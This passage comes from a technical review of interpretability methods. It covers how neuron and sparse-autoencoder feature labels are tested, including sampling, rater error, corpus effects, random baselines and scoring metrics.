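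Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose images that were likely to affect the answer. The ideal sampling probability is proportional to the size of each image's term in the sum above, which is large when the neuron is very active and the concept is present. They didn't know in advance which images contained the concept, so they used SigLIP to estimate this. They kept one fifth of the sampling probability uniform so that any image could be selected. They then corrected for the uneven sampling by weighting the images, so that an image ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. This method reduced the number of images they needed by a factor of about 13.

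The other difficulty was that the raters, who worked through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. When a concept is rare, errors of that size produce more false sightings than real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a concept is present before anyone looks. If two out of three raters say they see it, a majority vote counts it as present. Bayes' rule, however, gives a probability of

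0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

Even if all three raters see it, the probability is only about 0.66. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. With both methods, the cost of the full study fell from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. That paid for 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image.

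The study compared five labelling methods on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B-16, a transformer for images. Each label named or described a single concept.

| Method | How it finds a label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | Fits a concept to the whole range of activations | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches images and concepts with the model CLIP | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | Searches the dataset's category names | 0.147 | 0.117 |
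| MAIA | An agent that runs experiments on images | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the top images | 0.118 | 0.090 |

Linear explanations did best on both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only method designed to explain the entire range of activations. The two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to inconsistent quality and partly to a focus on highly activating images, which made the descriptions too specific to fit weaker activations.

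I̶n̶ practice the margin is less certain than the table suggests.

The researchers used SigLIP to help choose the linear explanations, guide the sampling and set the starting probabilities for combining the ratings, so the evaluation could favour labels that share SigLIP's mistakes. When they combined the ratings without SigLIP's probabilities, linear explanations still came first on both networks, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

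All the scores are low, which may be the more important result. Even the best method reached only about 0.2, so a one-concept label leaves most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained. Rater errors probably account for some of the low scores. The scores are also for ordinary neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on top examples to do better on sparse-autoencoder features, which are less polysemantic.

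### Texts that fit but do not activate the feature

To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts that should activate the component, whether or not they do. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to write them. For each feature, they collected 15 examples from two million tokens of text, ten of them top-activating and five from a sample weighted by activation. Each example consisted of the active token and ten tokens on either side. The model then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. If the examples all mentioned watermelons, for instance, the new texts should too. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it.

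The method doesn't use a label. If a researcher writes test texts from a label and the feature stays inactive, the label may be inaccurate or the feature may be unreliable, and it's hard to tell which. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

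The sensitivity test was applied to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 were suitable for testing, and most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was only 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence that a feature responds reliably.

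With only ten texts per feature, some of those 82 could have scored low by chance. A feature that responds to 80 per cent of suitable texts has about a 3 per cent chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Chance can't explain the 23 at the bottom, though, because fewer than one feature would be expected to score that low.

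The language model may have written unsuitable texts, so the researchers tested 102 texts, using only features with high label scores. Annotators compared each text with a feature's real examples without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the failed texts seemed unrelated. The sample was small and the annotators included two of the researchers, but the two percentages are close enough to make bad writing an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

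Sensitivity also fell as the number of features in an autoencoder, called its width, increased. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Smaller autoencoders of seven designs showed the same trend, including one design intended to avoid problems with scaling. Wider autoencoders reconstruct the model's state more accurately, and their features tend to have better label scores. Top-activating examples would show those benefits but not the loss of sensitivity.

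The researchers excluded rare features by requiring at least 15 activating examples in the two million tokens. They also required at least 90 per cent of the shortened examples to still activate the feature, which excluded many features that depend on more distant context. These filters removed 51 per cent of features at a width of 65,000 and 79 per cent at a million, so the results describe the more common and probably simpler features. The higher removal rate in wider autoencoders also makes the widths harder to compare directly. The test counts any activation above zero as a success, so a feature that responds faintly to every text would get a perfect score.

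### Feature absorption

One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, which results from the way researchers train sparse autoencoders. Tian and colleagues describe work by David Chanin and others on this effect, in which a general feature stays inactive on inputs where a more specific feature is active. For example, a mathematics feature might be active on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because algebra has its own feature.

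Training encourages this because it penalises the sum of the activations. Suppose the model represents mathematics with a direction m and algebra with a direction a, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On algebra text, its internal state is m + a. An autoencoder can describe that state in two ways:

- The mathematics feature points along m and the algebra feature along a. Both have an activation of 1, so the total is 2.
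- The algebra feature points along (m + a)/√2 and has an activation of √2. The mathematics feature is inactive, so the total is about 1.41.

Both descriptions reconstruct the state perfectly, but the one with a single active feature has a lower penalty. The algebra feature can include the mathematics direction because algebra is always mathematics. If algebra often appeared without mathematics, the combined direction would be wrong in those cases.

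The mathematics feature's top examples would contain geometry and calculus, and few readers would notice that algebra was absent. Someone who used the feature to find mathematical text would then miss all the algebra.

Some gaps of this kind occur because several features divide a pattern among them, rather than because of absorption. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, when they used 512 features, and three when they used 4,096. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the last to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The letters feature has poor sensitivity if its label is "base64", but changing the label to "letters in base64" largely fixes that. Their Arabic feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-" in a random set of examples, and another Arabic feature was active in exactly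 those places. Researchers should therefore check which other features are active in a gap before concluding that the model has missed the pattern.

A wider autoencoder has room for more specific features, so more absorption can occur. That would help explain why sensitivity falls as width increases, though Tian and colleagues did not test the cause of the decline they measured.

### Do weak activations matter?

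Many researchers accept labels that fit only the strong activations, and they have a reasonable argument. A feature's contribution is proportional to its activation, so an activation of 0.5 adds a tenth as much as an activation of 5. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the effect on the logits is also proportional, apart from a rescaling step. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text, despite many weak activations on other text. If weak activations are mostly noise from a slightly misaligned direction, describing them would make the label longer and less useful.

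The argument is weaker when there are many weak activations. In the invented case, if each token's activation is at the middle of its band, the 7,500 weakest tokens contribute 7,500 of the component's total activation of 18,000, or 42 per cent. The label fits only 4 per cent of the tokens in that band.

Weak activations may also matter in combination. Contributions from different components add up, so ten features with activations of 0.5 can have as much influence as one with an activation of 5 if they push in the same direction. Researchers who study circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, could miss part of the mechanism by ignoring weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about large activations is not conclusive for models with more than one layer, and that some polysemanticity may remain in the weak ones.

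Some evidence suggests that the strength of an activation carries information about its meaning. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) describes a method for suppressing one concept in a language model. The method uses the size of each activation to calculate the probability that it belongs to the target concept, then reduces the activation accordingly. Of the methods compared, it did the least damage to the model's general ability to predict text, while remaining competitive at removing the concept. If different concepts tend to produce different levels of activation in the same component, the component's top examples may show only one of them.

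Whether a label needs to fit the weak activations depends on how it will be used. It doesn't need to fit them for a monitor that raises an alarm only above a high cut-off, but a high cut-off lowers sensitivity. With a cut-off of 6, the label in the invented case fits 390 of 400 tokens, or 97.5 per cent, but those 390 are among 2,000 occurrences of the pattern, so sensitivity falls from 75 to 19.5 per cent. For a researcher who wants to switch the component off, the label needs to fit the weak activations too, because switching it off removes them along with the strong ones.

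### Choosing better examples

The simplest remedy is to include weaker activations in the display, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher samples them. For the invented component, the same label would appear to fit anywhere from 15 to 100 per cent of the examples:

| How the researcher chooses examples | Share expected to fit the label |
|---|---|
| The twenty highest activations | 100% |
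| Equal numbers from each of the five bands of activation | 61% |
| At random, with probability proportional to activation | 37% |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 15% |

Quantile sampling sorts the active tokens by activation and divides them into groups of equal size, such as five groups of 2,000. Sampling equally from each group gives every active token the same chance of selection, so the average over the groups estimates coverage. Weighting by activation instead estimates how much of the component's total activation the label explains, which is more relevant to the component's effect on the output. Activation bands of equal width are best for finding the level at which the label stops fitting. Reporting the result for each band or quantile is more informative than any single average, and the same applies to an expert's routed tokens ranked by impact score.

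Examples that are better for testing a label are not necessarily better for writing one. In a quantile sample from this component, 17 of 20 examples would not fit the pattern, and an explainer might write a vague label. Ji and colleagues similarly object to methods that explain every band, because low activations can lead to ambiguous interpretations. The success of linear explanations suggests that weak activations can improve a label, but that method fits weights to numbers and doesn't use a language model to find a common theme. A sensible compromise is to write the label from strong examples and test it on a quantile sample.

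Ji and colleagues first decide whether to label a neuron at all. They divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median and keep the neuron only if the ratio is above a threshold. A low ratio means that the neuron responds only a little more to its top images than to an ordinary image, so any pattern in the top images may be meaningless. For each neuron that passes, they generate new images of each proposed concept and check whether the neuron responds to them. One neuron scored 0.98 for "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for another concept that had seemed plausible from its top images. On ResNet-50, their labels averaged 86 per cent on this test, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect using the same vocabulary. Some of the improvement probably comes from discarding concepts that fail the test.

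The ratio is undefined for a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on only 1 per cent of tokens, because its median activation is zero. One could divide by the median over active tokens instead, but a high ratio would then be less reassuring. In the invented case, the peak is close to 10 and the median over active tokens is below 2. The component prefers some tokens to others, but its top examples are very unlike the tokens on which it is usually active.

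None of these sampling schemes measures sensitivity, because they all draw from tokens on which the component is active. To measure it, a researcher has to search for the pattern itself or generate new instances of it, as Tian and colleagues did with text and Ji and colleagues did with images.

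## How the choice of text changes the examples

Every method of sampling examples draws them from a corpus, and a different corpus can produce a different pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They found neurons that seemed to respond to one thing in questions from a website and to something unrelated in novels. They call this an illusion because each set of examples looks convincing on its own.

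### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from a random subset of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels.

BERT adds a special token to the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the vector at that token as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this vector from the last layer and called each of its 768 numbers a neuron, so a neuron has one activation per sentence rather than one per token. Each display showed the ten sentences from one corpus that activated a neuron most strongly, with no tokens highlighted.

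For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about what a song means. The top Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who searched only one of these corpora would have found a plausible label and had no reason to doubt it.

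To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. A random direction is a list of 768 random weights, and its activation on a sentence is the weighted sum of the numbers in the sentence's vector. A neuron is a direction where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

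Two annotators looked in each set of ten sentences for a property that at least three of them shared. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
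| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have had one. The corpus also affected whether a neuron looked interpretable. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six from novels.

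### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes: unusual corpora, local clustering and annotator error.

A simple classifier could predict with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's vector, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. The top-ranking sentences in one region need not resemble those in another.

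Every corpus also has a top ten, even if nothing in it activates the neuron strongly. When the researchers compared a neuron's top-ten activations between pairs of corpora, the ranges overlapped in 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any of the ten from the other, so a search of both corpora together would have shown only the stronger set. Some of the 2.5 patterns per neuron therefore probably describe fairly weak activations.

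Local clustering explains why the top-activating sentences share patterns. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences closest to a high-activating one usually resemble it and also have high activations. The top examples can therefore share a pattern that doesn't steadily strengthen as activation rises, just as the ten most easterly houses in a country will probably share a building style even if that style doesn't become steadily more pronounced towards the east.

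The researchers tested this by comparing how similar a neuron's top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1. Local clustering clearly contributes, but this is weak evidence that it is the main source of the patterns, as the researchers conclude.

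Annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

A few odd sentences appeared in many neurons' top tens. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from all the others filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Removing the most distant 1 or even 10 per cent of questions did not eliminate the illusion, but it is still worth checking whether a snippet shown for one component also appears for many others.

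### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The house example shows what Bolukbasi and colleagues call a local concept, which forms a cluster in the model's space but has no direction along which it increases. If mathematics were a global concept, it would have such a direction, and moving along it from any starting point would lead to more and more sentences about mathematics. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region one corpus occupies, so a label based on it that is accurate for Quora questions would be wrong for novels.

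Top examples aren't enough to distinguish these, so the researchers looked at each neuron's whole activation range. They sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether a token became steadily more common or steadily less common from the lowest group to the highest. Five groups in random order would pass this test 2/5! = 1/60 of the time, or 1.7 per cent. Between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs passed within a single corpus, but only 1.9 per cent passed in all four corpora.

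If the four corpora were unrelated, about 0.27 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.28 ≈ 0.5 per cent of pairs would have passed in all of them. The actual figure is almost four times that, so BERT seems to have some global directions. The tokens that passed most often were very common ones such as "can", "is" and "are". But only about one in fourteen of the pairs that passed in a given corpus passed in all four, and a researcher with one corpus could not have known which pairs those were.

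### Does this happen in newer models?

The study covered one early model and mainly its last layer, though an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there too. Its use of whole-sentence vectors probably made the problem worse, because ten sentences might happen to share a topic, style, length or grammatical form. A display that highlights tokens leaves the reader fewer possible interpretations.

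Sparsity should also make sparse-autoencoder features less vulnerable. A feature's activation is zero on most tokens, whereas a BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence. If the second corpus doesn't contain the feature's pattern, the researcher will often find few examples or none, which is more informative than finding ten misleading ones.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 report on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compares random samples of neurons and features. On manual inspection, the neurons in this larger model still typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The language model Claude 3 Opus also labelled 100 of each and predicted their activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. The comparison did not vary the corpus, but when a neuron responds to several patterns, its top examples will depend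 on which pattern is most common in the corpus.

### Corpus size and rare patterns

A search can also miss a pattern because the corpus is too small. Suppose a component responds most strongly to something that occurs once in every ten million tokens, and a researcher searches two million. If the occurrences are independent, the probability of finding none is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^2,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

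So about 82 per cent of the time, the display will show whatever produces the next-strongest activations. The table applies the same calculation to corpora from earlier sections.

| Search corpus | Tokens | Expected occurrences | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early display of 600+ features | 500,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Herbst and colleagues | 2 million | 0.2 | 82% |
| Neuronpedia's page for the "top" feature | 3.1 million | 0.31 | 73% |
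| OpenAI's neuron labels | 3.8 million | 0.38 | 68% |
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |

Two million tokens is a common choice. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the same amount to label features.

A reader needs to see the pattern more than once to recognise it. Even 100 million tokens would contain only about ten examples, enough to fill half of a twenty-snippet display. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least twenty, the text would need to be about 280 million tokens long.

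Rare patterns often cluster in real text, which makes the problem worse. If each document that contains the pattern contains it ten times, a two-million-token search of whole documents will miss it about 98 per cent of the time. Taking one short sequence from each of many documents, as Herbst and colleagues did, avoids most of this extra risk.

A researcher studying a rare feature may notice that the search found very few examples, but an expert's display will always be full, even if the corpus contains little of the text it specializes in. OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert receives 250,000 tokens in a two-million-token search. A larger corpus would help, but if a researcher suspects that an expert handles chemical formulae, searching a few chemistry papers takes much less work.

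### Random directions have coherent examples too

The BERT study also found that random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A random direction is a list of random numbers rather than a meaningful unit of the model, yet its top ten sentences usually had something in common. Coherent top examples therefore can't show that a component is a meaningful unit. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that such patterns are weak evidence about how a model represents anything.

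The samples were too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally interpretable. With 25 sets of one and 33 of the other, the true difference could plausibly be about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between either group and random sentences is much too large to be due to chance.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a related test on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder has two sets of weights. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The researchers trained autoencoders normally and in three restricted versions:

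- Frozen decoder: the features' directions stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

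The language model GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 random features from each version, using up to 15 top-activating sequences per feature. It then used each label to predict which of 100 other sequences would activate the feature. On a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 0.90 for the normal autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Features in the restricted versions included one for future events and deadlines and another for words expressing kindness.

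The result is striking, but it doesn't show that random directions are nearly as interpretable as learned ones. With a soft-frozen decoder, a direction at the limit is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so d can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept that the model represents. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. The encoder, which determines the top-activating examples, was also free to learn.

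The frozen encoder, the closest equivalent to BERT's random directions, did much worse. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing would score 0.5. That is still a lot of readable features for random weights, and an autoencoder with 73,728 features would easily contain enough of them to fill a long list of examples.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal and restricted autoencoders on how well single features identify a concept and how well edits to the features change the model's answers. Normal autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first task and 20 of 30 on the second. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

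More demanding comparisons tend to favour learned features. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, applied the same naming procedure to autoencoder features and random directions, and the autoencoder features scored higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a learned dictionary with a random one, each with 131,072 directions and about the same average number active per token. The learned dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on biomedical matching tasks, on a measure that equals 1 when the correct match always ranks first. The comparison was not perfectly even, because 11 per cent of the random features were never active on the sample used to set the threshold.

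### Readable features from untrained models

A random direction in a trained model may still pick up structure the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed that possibility by replacing the trained weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and randomised models, labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model use the labels to tell correctly highlighted snippets from incorrectly highlighted ones.

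In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random version did noticeably worse, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found earlier in a one-layer model.

An untrained model can produce readable features because it still treats the same token consistently. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sums of a few token-related directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for each token. Real layers are more complicated, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks with non-linear steps also preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random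 vector, label scores fell to near chance.

The examples fit this explanation. One feature from an untrained model has the token "trainers" highlighted in all its top examples, which mention tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. Another responds to the letters "lat" in a Los Angeles Times web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. By contrast, a feature from the trained model responds to "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and its label describes economic concepts.

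Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is low when a feature's activation falls on one token and high when it is spread over many:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the total activation in the top examples that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in randomised models it tended to stay low. Features from the noise experiment also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a good sign. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high label scores.

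Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and untrained models:

- *SAEBench* compares trained and random versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained version did better on most measures, but only slightly better on label scores.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in the raw dimensions of three newer models. Average scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 for the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for random ones. A search for new features in the random models produced one candidate from 600 attempts, and its tokens had no common meaning.
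- The survey describes a test on models of chess games. Features from a trained model could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model.

These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, who say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones. A feature for the word "trainers" gets a good label score because it is easy to describe, but it does not help reconstruct a chessboard, and a search for groups of related tokens probably wouldn't count it as meaningful.

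Retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point may also help separate learned features from accidental ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a random version of GPT-2 could get high label scores but did not reappear after such retraining. However, measures of reappearance also need their own random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that with limited computing power, the similarity between runs could be within 1.5 per cent of the value for random dictionaries, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

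### What a second corpus and a random baseline can settle

If the top examples from a second corpus show a different pattern, the original label does not describe the component in general. The difference doesn't show which label is right, or whether a broader one would cover both patterns, but comparing the activations helps. Suppose a feature peaks at 8.0 on questions about songs and at 1.1 on sentences from novels. The examples from novels then describe only its weak activations. If the peaks are 8.0 and 7.6, the feature has a second strong pattern, and the label should mention it.

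If the pattern stays the same in both corpora, that is useful evidence for the label, unless the corpora have the same gaps. Minimal pairs are still the better test for properties that occur together in both corpora, such as months and dates.

Random baselines answer a different question, which depends on what the researcher randomises:

| Baseline | What it suggests if the real component does better |
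|---|---|
| Random snippets from the same corpus | The top examples share more than the corpus does in general |
| Random directions in the same model | This direction is more coherent than an arbitrary one |
| The same method on an untrained model | The pattern depends on something the model learned |
| A fresh random vector for every token | The labelling method does not give high scores to noise |

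A label may be wrong even if the component scores above a baseline. If the component scores no higher, it may still be meaningful, because the test may be too easy to distinguish it from the baseline. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) takes the findings of Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues as evidence that the scores are insensitive to the model, and shows that the way researchers build test items can also raise scores.

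A researcher could replace an expert's router with a random one, since the expert has no single direction to randomise. A router gives similar vectors similar scores, so even a random one would tend to send repeated tokens and closely related words to the same expert. If an expert's top examples are all forms of one word, they may therefore show nothing about what the router has learned.

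## What a label's score measures

If features from an untrained model score almost as well as features from a trained one, the test may be too easy. Its difficulty depends on the scorer's task, the snippets it receives and the method used to turn its answers into a score. Each of these can raise a score without making the label more accurate.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, OpenAI's original test, scores a label by the correlation between predicted and real activations. The correlation pools the tokens from all the snippets and ignores scale, so a scorer that predicts 0, 1 and 2 where the real activations are 0, 4 and 8 gets a perfect score.

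In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced two tests that use less compute and need only a yes or no for each snippet. In detection, the scorer reads an unmarked snippet and decides whether it contains an instance of the label. "Yes" is correct if the feature is active anywhere in the snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token is an instance of the label.

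The table applies the tests to snippets from their prompts. The label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

| Test | What the scorer sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Getty Images Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss | A number for every token, high at "tight end" and near zero elsewhere |
| Detection | Getty Images Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss | Yes |
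| Fuzzing | Getty Images Patriots «tight end» Rob Gronkowski had his boss | Yes |
| Fuzzing | LSU «defensive» end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks «to the» | No |

In detection and fuzzing, the scorer judges five snippets at a time, after a few worked examples. These examples are inconsistent about what this label covers. In the detection prompt, the answer for a snippet about a defensive end is "no", but the fuzzing prompt counts a marked "end" in the same phrase as correct.

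A label can score high on one test and low on another because the tests measure different things. One feature was active mostly on "is", and its label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a scorer shown a marked "is" will classify it as a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain a linking verb. Another feature's label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked web address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

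Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues estimated that testing 100,000 features, with 100 snippets per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost $676 with fuzzing, $588 with detection and $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation.

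### How the choice of test items decides the result

Detection and fuzzing need positives, which are snippets that activate the component, and negatives, which are snippets that don't. Because the two groups are often unequal in size, many researchers report balanced accuracy. This averages the scorer's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, so guessing gives 0.5.

How a researcher samples the invented component's active tokens affects both how well its label seems to fit and the label's balanced accuracy. The label fits 500 of the 990,000 inactive tokens, or 0.05 per cent. This example assumes that each test item is a single token, the negatives are random, and the scorer applies the label perfectly.

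| How the researcher chooses positives | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty highest activations | 100% | 99.95% | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers from each activation band | 61% | 99.95% | 0.80 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 15% | 99.95% | 0.57 |

Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 negatives and 100 positives, with ten positives from each activation decile. Labels written from top examples rejected negatives well but missed many weaker positives. Labels written from examples across the whole range scored higher on average. For one feature, the label written from top examples described buffers that separate or protect things, and it scored 0.74 on detection. The label written from the broader sample also included "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93.

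This is evidence against writing labels only from strong examples, but labels written from the broader sample sometimes did much worse. For another feature, the explainer used the broader sample to write a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The label from the top examples described food and leftovers and scored 0.89. A researcher could use the money saved by cheap tests to write a label each way and keep the better one.

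Random negatives are usually too easy to reject. Most sparse-autoencoder features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of text, so a random snippet is unlikely to contain even the right word. For example, the feature labelled "names of months" in the earlier case responds to them only inside dates. Hardly any random snippets mention a month, so the scorer will reject nearly all of them and the label will score highly. If the negatives are instead sentences like "March is usually wet here", the scorer will wrongly accept them all, and balanced accuracy will fall to 0.5. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding hard negatives among snippets that activate a feature whose direction is close to that of the feature being tested.

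Negative examples are hard to find for experts. An expert in OLMoE-1B-7B receives an eighth of all tokens on average. If these tokens were scattered independently, about 98.6 per cent of 32-token snippets (1 − (7/8)³²) would contain at least one. A detection test for an expert therefore needs a stricter definition of "active", such as a minimum impact score.

The balance between positives and negatives also affects some measures. A common one is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

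F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Consider a rule that ignores the label and always answers "yes". It finds every positive, so R = 1. If a share p of the items are positive, the same share of its "yes" answers are correct, so P = p. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 when half the items are positive and 0.26 when 15 per cent are. The next table compares the rule with an invented label that leads the scorer to accept 80 per cent of positives and 10 per cent of negatives.

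| Share of items that are positive | F1 for always answering "yes" | F1 for the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

An F1 of about 0.67 could come from a fairly good label on one set of items or from no label at all on another. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.50 for the rule and 0.85 for the label in every row.

### Measures that miss a bad label

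Two sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reveal a different weakness in balanced accuracy. Both start with a correct list of the inputs that contain a concept. The missing-labels test deletes half the entries at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to dogs. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change.

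Oikarinen, Yan and Weng applied the tests to 18 measures. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in each test. The five that passed were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54 per cent of real neurons in the extra-labels test.

The failures mostly occur with rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs and a neuron is active on exactly those. Adding 1,000 random inputs to the record makes the label wrong for half the inputs in the record. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 1,000 errors are spread over 999,000 negatives. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, which lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

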